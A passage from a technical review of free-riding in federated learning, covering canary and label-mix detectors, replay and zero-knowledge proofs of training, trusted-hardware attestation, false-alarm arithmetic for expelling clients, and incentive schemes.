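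The alignment test did at least as well as the simple statistics in every row, and its scores did not fall as the number of free-riders grew. STD-DAGMM scored between 0.00 and 0.71 in the same experiments. When the server excluded the clients that failed the alignment test, the global model converged almost as it did without free-riders. The loss test did badly, and with 40 free-riders it scored below the 0.57 that would result from flagging every client. The paper doesn't explain why.

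These are good results for the alignment test, but they come only from IID data. It is also unclear how many images each client had. Recasens and colleagues say they gave each client 4,000, which would total 400,000 for 100 clients, but the dataset has only 60,000. Either the clients had fewer images in these runs or they shared many of them.

The tests are sensitive to their settings. On IID data in ten classes, the loss test scored 0.60 against disguised free-riding with one pass through the canaries and 0.99 with five. The label tests depend on how the server estimates the mix of labels. Against delta weights with noise on strongly non-IID data, the diversity test scored 0.96 with the method described above and 0.30 with another. For the consistency test in what seems to be the same situation, the paper reports 0.82 in one table and 0.05 in another. An operator should try these tests on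 simulated free-riders with data like the federation's own before relying on them.

Recasens and colleagues have released an app that does this in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. It includes DAGMM and the simple statistics for comparison, and runs as a simulation or on real clients. It can also exclude flagged clients from the average, but doesn't by default.

Running time is not much of an obstacle. The table gives the server's time per round with 100 clients, 20 of them free-riders:

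| Detector | Seconds per round |
|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 0.19 |
| Label-mix tests | 0.30 |
| Canary alignment | 1.97 |
| Canary loss | 2.58 |
| STD-DAGMM | 16.62 |

Over 1,000 rounds, the loss test would take 43 minutes and STD-DAGMM more than four and a half hours. These times don't include the clients' extra training on the canaries. Three passes through 100 canaries add 7.5% to the training of a client with 4,000 examples, but the clinic with 40 scans would train more than seven times as much on canaries as on its own data.

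### Training on the canaries alone

FRIDA's canary tests assume that a free-rider lacks the computing power to train on the canaries. This is hard to accept, because the canaries make up only about 7% of an honest client's training in FRIDA's experiments. The server also supplies the canaries already labeled, so even a free-rider with no data of its own can train on them.

Recasens and colleagues tested a free-rider that trained only on the canaries. It passed the alignment test because its update pointed towards them. In the idealised arithmetic, the cosine between its update and each canary is 0.1, more than twice that of a client with 4,000 examples. The server could also treat very high values as suspicious, but it couldn't distinguish this free-rider from the clinic with 40 scans, which has a cosine of 0.098.

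The loss test could still distinguish this free-rider from the honest clients. Recasens and colleagues also say the trick doesn't work against the label-mix tests, but they report an experiment only on the canary tests. They didn't try a free-rider that starts from the delta-weights forgery and then trains on the canaries. Its canary loss would probably be closer to an honest client's, because it would start from a better model.

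Like most detectors, FRIDA's tests don't work under ordinary secure aggregation, and local differential privacy makes the canary tests useless. The diversity test does better against some forgeries, scoring 0.88 against the advanced attack and 0.97 against disguised free-riding at the strongest level of protection tested. But against delta weights with noise, it scored between 0.16 and 0.39 across the three levels, so a free-rider that recycles the last global change would often escape detection.

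The label-mix tests also pose a privacy risk. A hospital's label mix may reveal how many of its patients have a particular disease, and the server can estimate that mix without the hospital noticing. Recasens and colleagues say operators should use FRIDA responsibly and with the clients' knowledge. In a federation of organisations, the contract is the obvious place to agree on its use.

Clients can also add evidence of their training to the model themselves. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) studies a design in which clients train only the lower layers of the model. Each client teaches the model a secret watermark, a pattern that makes it give a particular wrong answer. To show that it took part, the client discloses the pattern, and the others check whether it works. In a test with three honest clients, the pattern almost never worked for a free-rider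 that reused the previous round's layers, and a free-rider's forged pattern worked 18.53% of the time. But a client could presumably train only on its watermark, much as a free-rider can train on canaries. The method also requires a federation to let every client put a small backdoor into the model.

### Replaying the training

A stricter approach is to require clients to prove that they did the training. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, in which the client saves intermediate versions of its model and records which examples it used between them. A verifier can then repeat selected parts of the training and compare the results. This exposes a free-rider that has no intermediate versions to show, but the verifier needs the training data, which federated learning is meant to keep private.

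*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter form of replay that needs less computation, for companies that pay somebody else to fine-tune a model. As in OPFL, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of training and allows for small differences between honest calculations. The method caught every provider that skipped part of a batch or reused old updates, and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches under fixed settings. On a language model, it added 14.3% to the computation.

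That overhead is low enough for many federations, but OVIG does not keep the data private when the committee checks a stretch. It would suit a federation whose members are willing to show an auditor samples of their data. OPFL's method of replaying steps on secret pieces of the data suits other federations better, though it is much slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that the client knows a dataset from which the agreed algorithm produces the client's model. Cryptographic commitments keep both the data and the model hidden. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023) proposes such proofs for federated learning because a participant could otherwise submit suitable random numbers instead of training.

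Proving is much slower than training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is harder to prove than a model's answers because it is long and often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. The figures below for VeriML and zkDL come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the figure for Kaizen from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and the last row from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025):

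| System | What it proves | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training a small digit recogniser, batch of 128 | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 for the training itself |
| zkDL | One step for a network with 10 million parameters, batch of 64, on a graphics processor | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One step for VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | One step for a language-model adapter, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the adapter's size |

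The rows are not a ranking because the tasks and hardware differ, but the range is wide enough to matter. A client with 4,000 images in batches of 64 takes 63 steps to go through them once. Proving one such round would take nearly 16 hours at Kaizen's speed and about a minute at zkDL's. The server can check the proofs quickly in either case. For the language-model adapter, checking took 7.6 milliseconds per step, or 132 milliseconds for a combined proof of 10,000 steps.

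Honest clients do most of this extra computation, since they have to prove their work too. If one plain free-rider among ten clients adds little more than a tenth to the training time, a proof that takes eleven times as long as the training is a poor way to reduce the delay. The proof makes more sense when the model is valuable and the federation wants to keep it from anyone who hasn't helped train it.

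Operators should also check what a "proof of training" proves. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) gives that name to a proof of the submitted model's accuracy. A plain free-rider could return the global model and still prove that it is accurate. zkLLMPoT likewise proves a language model's loss on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the model. This is much faster than proving the training itself, and the main operations take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is useful for checking a supplier's claims about a finished model, but it doesn't show who did the training.

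### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. Through a process called attestation, the processor can sign a statement identifying the code that ran there. A free-rider could not pass off a subtraction as training, because the signed statement would be missing or would identify the wrong code.

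*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a remote attestation system for small devices. A protected recorder logs the path that the training program takes and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. Each client's signed report must include a new random number that the server sends each round, so the client cannot reuse an old report. On Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel lengthened training by 9% to 20%, and the server took 2 to 6 milliseconds to check a report.

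Sentinel's threat model doesn't fit free-riding well. It assumes that an outsider has broken into a client's device through a software flaw and that some of the device's privileged code remains uncompromised. A free-rider owns the device and can change that code. Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel against sabotage and backdoors, but not against clients that skipped training.

In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) make the more suitable assumption that the client controls its own operating system and can even read the protected memory. For every task, the hardware signs a record linking the fingerprints of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor connects these records into a graph of the whole training run. The graph will have a gap if a client skips a round, and a mismatched fingerprint if the client changes its dataset midway. This would expose dynamic free-riders,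 and can work alongside secure aggregation because the auditor doesn't need to see the updates.

The system reduced training speed by less than 12% on six models, the largest of which was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Checking simulated records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. The full design needs a firmware change that only the processor's manufacturer can make, so Guo and colleagues tested a version with slightly weaker security on existing AMD processors.

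They exclude advanced physical attacks, which leaves a gap when the suspected client keeps the machine in its own building. SecurityWeek describes research in which physical access was enough to defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. A federation could reduce this risk by having clients train on a cloud provider's machines, if the clients' rules on patient or customer data permit it.

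### Genuine training on worthless data

None of these proofs shows that the data were real or useful. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026) for decision-tree models, the prover only has to know some dataset that yields the model. A client could commit to random images with random labels, train on them as agreed and obtain a valid proof. The same is true of synthetic data, or of a few duplicated samples, as in the free-rider test by Ukaye and colleagues. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that correct training on biased input still produces a biased model. Guo and colleagues say that ExclaveFL doesn't detect data that a client corrupted before training.

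Proofs of training work best against free-riders that want to save computation, because a client that has to train anyway saves little by using worthless data. They are much less effective against a client that has no data or doesn't want its data to benefit competitors.

A federation can narrow the gap by extending the proof to the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to its dataset and model, and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. They could ask how many records are duplicates, for example, and learn only the number. ExclaveFL can attest that a client ran an agreed data-cleaning program before training. In a test that removed abusive text, this added 2% to GPT-2's training time. A federation could use the same mechanism for a program that looks for duplicate or implausible records.

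Good synthetic data might pass such checks. Someone other than the client must vouch for the records to exclude synthetic ones, such as a laboratory that signs each result when issuing it. The client could then prove that it trained only on signed records, although it could still pick the least informative ones.

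## What to do about a suspected free-rider

When a detector flags a client, the operator can leave out one of the client's updates, send it a worse model or expel it. The best choice depends largely on how often the detector flags honest clients.

### How false alarms add up

An operator who expels clients on their first flag can lose most of the federation. Suppose a federation has 95 honest clients and five free-riders that never train, and its detector flags 2% of honest clients and 80% of free-riders in each round. On average it flags 1.9 honest clients and four free-riders per round, so about a third of the flagged clients are honest. If false alarms are independent from one round to the next, an honest client gets through 50 rounds without one with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. The detector therefore flags about 64% of the honest clients, or about 60 of them, at least once in 50 rounds.

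Waiting for several flags greatly reduces these mistakes, but it takes longer and misses clients that forge only occasionally:

| Flags required | Honest clients that reach this in 50 rounds | Average wait for a free-rider that never trains | Chance that five forged rounds alone produce enough flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% (60 clients) | 1.25 rounds | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% (25) | 2.5 rounds | 99% |
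| 3 | 8% (7) | 3.75 rounds | 94% |
| 4 | 1.8% (2) | 5 rounds | 74% |
| 5 | 0.3% (fewer than 1) | 6.25 rounds | 33% |

It also helps to count only recent flags. If the operator acts on three flags within any ten consecutive rounds, at most 1.3% of honest clients reach three in 50 rounds, while a free-rider that never trains still reaches three in about four rounds. A client that forged its update every fifth round would usually escape, but it would still do 80% of its training. Requiring three flags in a row is riskier, because a dynamic free-rider can avoid a third consecutive flag by training every third round.

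All of this depends on false alarms being independent, and they often aren't. If two hospitals with unusual patients cause nearly all the false alarms, the average rate is still 2%, but the detector flags the same two hospitals round after round. Requiring more flags then doesn't protect those hospitals, which are the clients most likely to be wrongly accused.

Real detectors can also have much higher false-alarm rates. Recasens and colleagues used a threshold of one standard deviation, which flags about a third of normally distributed scores. At that rate, 30 of the 95 honest clients are flagged in each round, and 98% of honest clients are flagged at least once in ten rounds. In one of Nakamura's tests of S2-WEF without free-riders, the false-alarm rate was 8.8%. An operator with that rate would have to set the limit at ten flags in 50 rounds so that only about 1% of honest clients reach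 it.

When one of the ten clients was free-riding, S2-WEF's false-alarm rate was only 0.6% to 1.9%, probably because the free-rider replaced an honest client as the one that looked most unusual. A false-alarm rate measured during an attack may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a federation where every client is honest.

### Leaving out the update or expelling the client

The mildest response is to leave a flagged client's update out of that round's average but still send the client the new model. Nakamura does this. If the client was honest, the federation loses one update, and the client can contribute again in the next round. Because every client continues from the same model, a false alarm doesn't make an honest client's next update look more unusual.

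Leaving out the zero updates that plain free-riders send returns training to the pace it would have without them, but the free-riders still get the model. Nakamura acknowledges that this may be unfair and leaves designing suitable incentives to future work.

Expelling a free-rider cuts off its access to the shared model, but expulsion quickly becomes less useful as training goes on. If honest clients remove 10% of the remaining error each round, about 10% of the original error is left after 22 rounds and about 1% after 44. A free-rider expelled in round 44 already has a nearly finished model, and a selfish one could finish it on its own data.

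The RFFL reputation scheme expels clients permanently. In Xu and Lyu's test, it took at most five rounds to remove free-riders that sent random numbers. But expulsion can go wrong when attackers are numerous. In the same paper, with five honest clients and up to ten that deliberately mislabelled one digit, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold, and in almost every run only attackers remained. The honest clients then trained alone and their accuracy stayed high, so it could not be used to detect that the scheme had expelled the wrong group.

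Given these costs, I suggest that the operator respond gradually, leaving out the update after one flag, asking for stronger evidence after about three flags in ten rounds, and expelling the client only if it cannot provide any.

 The evidence could be a replay of randomly chosen training steps, or signed records from trusted hardware.

### A separate model for suspects

WEF-Defense trains one model for the suspects and another for the other clients. If the only suspect is a free-rider that uses delta weights, it submits the difference between the last two models it received. The server adds that difference to the suspects' model, so the free-rider computes the same difference in the next round. The suspects' model therefore keeps changing by the same amount in the direction of the honest clients' last update before the separation, even after their own updates have shrunk or changed direction.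 This would explain why Chen and colleagues found that the suspects' model stayed poor or got worse after the separation.

An honest client that lands in the suspects' group by mistake can still train, though perhaps alone and from a worse starting point.

Failing to catch a free-rider is also harmful. If the server judges clients afresh in each round and catches a free-rider 80% of the time, the free-rider has an 89% chance of going undetected at least once in the last ten rounds. It needs only one such round to get the honest clients' current model. The server can prevent this by keeping suspects in their group for longer, but then honest clients it wrongly suspects also stay there longer.

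### Models matched to contribution

CFFL and RFFL give each client a model whose quality depends on its reputation. Both send clients with higher reputations more of the combined update, starting with its largest values.

CFFL bases reputation on the accuracy of each client's submission on the server's validation data. It divides that accuracy by the sum of all clients' accuracies, multiplies by 5, applies the hyperbolic sine to exaggerate differences, and averages the resulting score with the client's previous reputation. Suppose four honest clients' submissions reach 90% accuracy. A fifth client that sends noise and reaches 10% gets a score that is 9% of theirs, and the scheme soon removes it. If the fifth client instead returns a good copy of the model and reaches 88%, its score is 97% of theirs.

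When clients' datasets differ in size, CFFL also scales what each client receives by its dataset's size. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* used known sizes in its experiments, but in a real federation a free-rider could claim to have a large dataset and receive more.

RFFL withholds part of the update from clients with low reputations, but this penalty is milder than the number of withheld values suggests. A client whose reputation is a third of the highest receives the third of the values that are largest in magnitude. If the values are roughly normally distributed, that third accounts for 82% of the update's squared length.

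Chen and colleagues compared these schemes with WEF-Defense when one client in ten used delta weights on non-IID data. The table gives the accuracy of the best model the free-rider obtained:

| Task | No defence | CFFL | RFFL | WEF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.10% | 40.42% | 71.31% | 20.22% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 84.44% | 19.12% | 17.52% | 9.45% |
| Traffic signs | 94.22% | 23.35% | 28.43% | 30.04% |
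| Income records | 77.00% | 63.62% | 49.92% | 51.82% |
| Bank customers | 80.63% | 50.52% | 57.09% | 50.00% |

Separate models kept the free-rider's accuracy lowest on three tasks, CFFL did so on traffic signs, and RFFL did so on income records.

Giving clients models that match their contributions can also hurt honest clients. On digits with 20 clients, the best client reached 93.25% accuracy under CFFL, compared with 90.64% when training alone and 96.26% under FedAvg, so it got less than half of the gain that ordinary collaboration would have given it. In Xu and Lyu's later comparison on evenly divided photographs, CFFL clients averaged 39% and clients training alone averaged 46%, so a client in that position would do better to leave. RFFL clients averaged 61% in the same comparison. But when Chen and colleagues made nine of ten clients free-riders in a test on photographs, the honest client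 averaged 44% under RFFL, compared with 52% under CFFL and 78% under WEF-Defense.

### Audits by the other clients

PASS has clients audit one another in every round. The server sends each client the others' previous updates, and the client uses its own data to measure how much each update changes the model's accuracy. The server averages these reports into a contribution score for each client and removes clients that score below a threshold.

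Wang and colleagues tested several thresholds with ten honest clients and one to 20 selfish free-riders. A higher threshold coefficient makes the rule more lenient:

| Threshold coefficient | Free-riders removed | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 56% |
| 1.50 | 90% | 34% |
| 1.75 | 85% | 23% |
| 2.00 | 55% | 16% |

The setting chosen for PASS was 1.75. The averages don't show how uneven the results were. At that setting, PASS removed all of the free-riders when there were 20 but only 40% of them when there were 15. Even the most lenient setting removed about one honest client in six, which is hard to accept when removal is permanent.

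The printed formula for PASS also needs checking before use. Under the paper's assumption that a client's score barely changes between rounds, the score always lies between 1.00 and 1.05. With 11 clients and a coefficient of 1.75, the removal threshold is about 0.05, so PASS would never remove a client. The software presumably rescales the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The audits give free-riders new ways to cheat. They receive every other client's update and could copy one instead of recycling the global change. They also report on the other clients and could lie. PASS adds noise to the updates and deletes 90% of their values, mainly to protect privacy and reduce traffic, and this would make copying harder. By the paper's estimate, the pruned audit traffic is about 0.9 times the ordinary traffic with ten clients, but it would be almost ten times the ordinary traffic with 100.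 Wang and colleagues did not measure the communication traffic.

### Why a client may choose not to train

Detection would matter less if clients had good reasons to train. Suppose two hospitals share a model that is worth 5 to each of them if one trains and 8 if both do. Training costs a hospital 4. If both always receive the same model, one hospital's payoffs are:

| | The other trains | The other does not train |
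|---|---|---|
| It trains | 8 − 4 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| It does not train | 5 | 0 |

If the other hospital trains, a hospital's payoff is 5 if it doesn't train and 4 if it does. One hospital therefore ends up doing all the work, and their combined payoff is 6 instead of the 8 they would get if both trained. If a hospital that doesn't train gets no model, its payoff is always 0, and training is the better choice whatever the other does. A milder penalty would also work, as long as the free-rider's model is worth less than 4.

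The penalty falls on whichever clients the detector flags, so detection errors weaken the incentive to train. Suppose a flagged hospital keeps only its own model, which is worth 5 if it trained one and nothing if it didn't. With no false alarms, training is the better choice once the detector catches more than 20% of free-riders. If the detector also flags 64% of honest clients, as in the example with expulsion on the first flag, it has to catch more than 58% of free-riders.

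*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) analyses the same problem with any number of clients. A client's payoff is the model's accuracy minus the cost of the examples the client collects. In one version, accuracy with m examples is a − 2√(k/m), where a is the best possible accuracy and k measures the task's difficulty. With a = 0.95, k = 1 and a cost of 0.001 per example, a client working alone maximises its payoff by collecting 100 examples, which gives 75% accuracy.

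A client working alone would stop at 100 examples, where the accuracy gained from one more only just offsets the effort of collecting it. A second client that receives the same model therefore has no reason to contribute. Ten such clients would collect 100 examples between them and reach only 75% accuracy, although 100 each would have given them 89%. Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic" free-riding.

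Their remedy is to make the accuracy of each client's model depend on how much data the client contributes. The server can lower a model's accuracy by adding noise or by training it on less data. To keep clients from leaving, it must never give a client a worse model than the client could train alone, a condition that CFFL failed in the photograph test. The remedy requires no payments, but the analysis assumes that clients send their examples to the server, which can then count them. In federated learning the server sees only updates, so it would need a reliable detector to apply the remedy.

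Free-riding can create even more work for the other clients when clients have different data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example in which two clients, Alice and Bob, both need a model that handles two kinds of case. Alice's cases are 98% one kind and 2% the other, and Bob's are the reverse. If each labels one example, they have about a 96% chance of covering both kinds. If Bob labels none, Alice needs 149 examples to be 95% sure of finding one of the kind Bob usually sees. Neither can then reach 95% with less labeling of their own by changing course alone, so the arrangement can persist.

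Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner assign each client a number of examples and pay the client exactly what those examples cost it. Finding the cheapest assignment is computationally hard, but they give an efficient method for finding one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The payments remove clients' reason to misreport their data. They don't prevent forged updates, because Procaccia and colleagues assume the planner can make clients supply what it assigned. A client that could fake its contribution would receive both the payment and the model.

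*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) bases rewards on a scoring function instead of the shared model's accuracy. In its model, this stops free-riding from being an equilibrium, though nobody takes part if contributing is too burdensome. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) looks for tipping points at which one client's departure leads others to leave. The risk of such a chain of departures is another reason to avoid expelling honest clients by mistake.

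### Contracts, inspections and limited access

Contracts like those in the interview study by Kuo and colleagues can penalise free-riding, but as Nakamura notes, the operator cannot use them to verify that training takes place. In the example of the two hospitals, a hospital gains 1 by free-riding. If the chance of detecting and proving it is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 20, five times the cost of training, to deter it. A contract is more useful if it gives the operator the right to audit, requires clients to keep training records, and states what evidence justifies suspension and how a client can appeal.

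Inspecting a client's data before it joins can show that it has suitable records on that day. This should keep out anonymous free-riders, which have no data, but a selfish free-rider would pass. The inspector could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. If the client later has to prove its training, the operator can check that it used the inspected data.

An operator can also keep the finished model on its own servers and let clients query it. This does not check whether a client trained, but it lets the operator exclude a free-rider at any time by closing its account, whereas a downloaded model cannot be recalled. However, clients in ordinary federated learning need the current parameters to train, so a free-rider that stays until the last round already has nearly the finished model. Limiting access works better in split designs, where clients hold only some of the layers,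 or when the operator finishes the training itself on data that clients never see. Even then, a client with enough queries could train an imitation on the model's answers.
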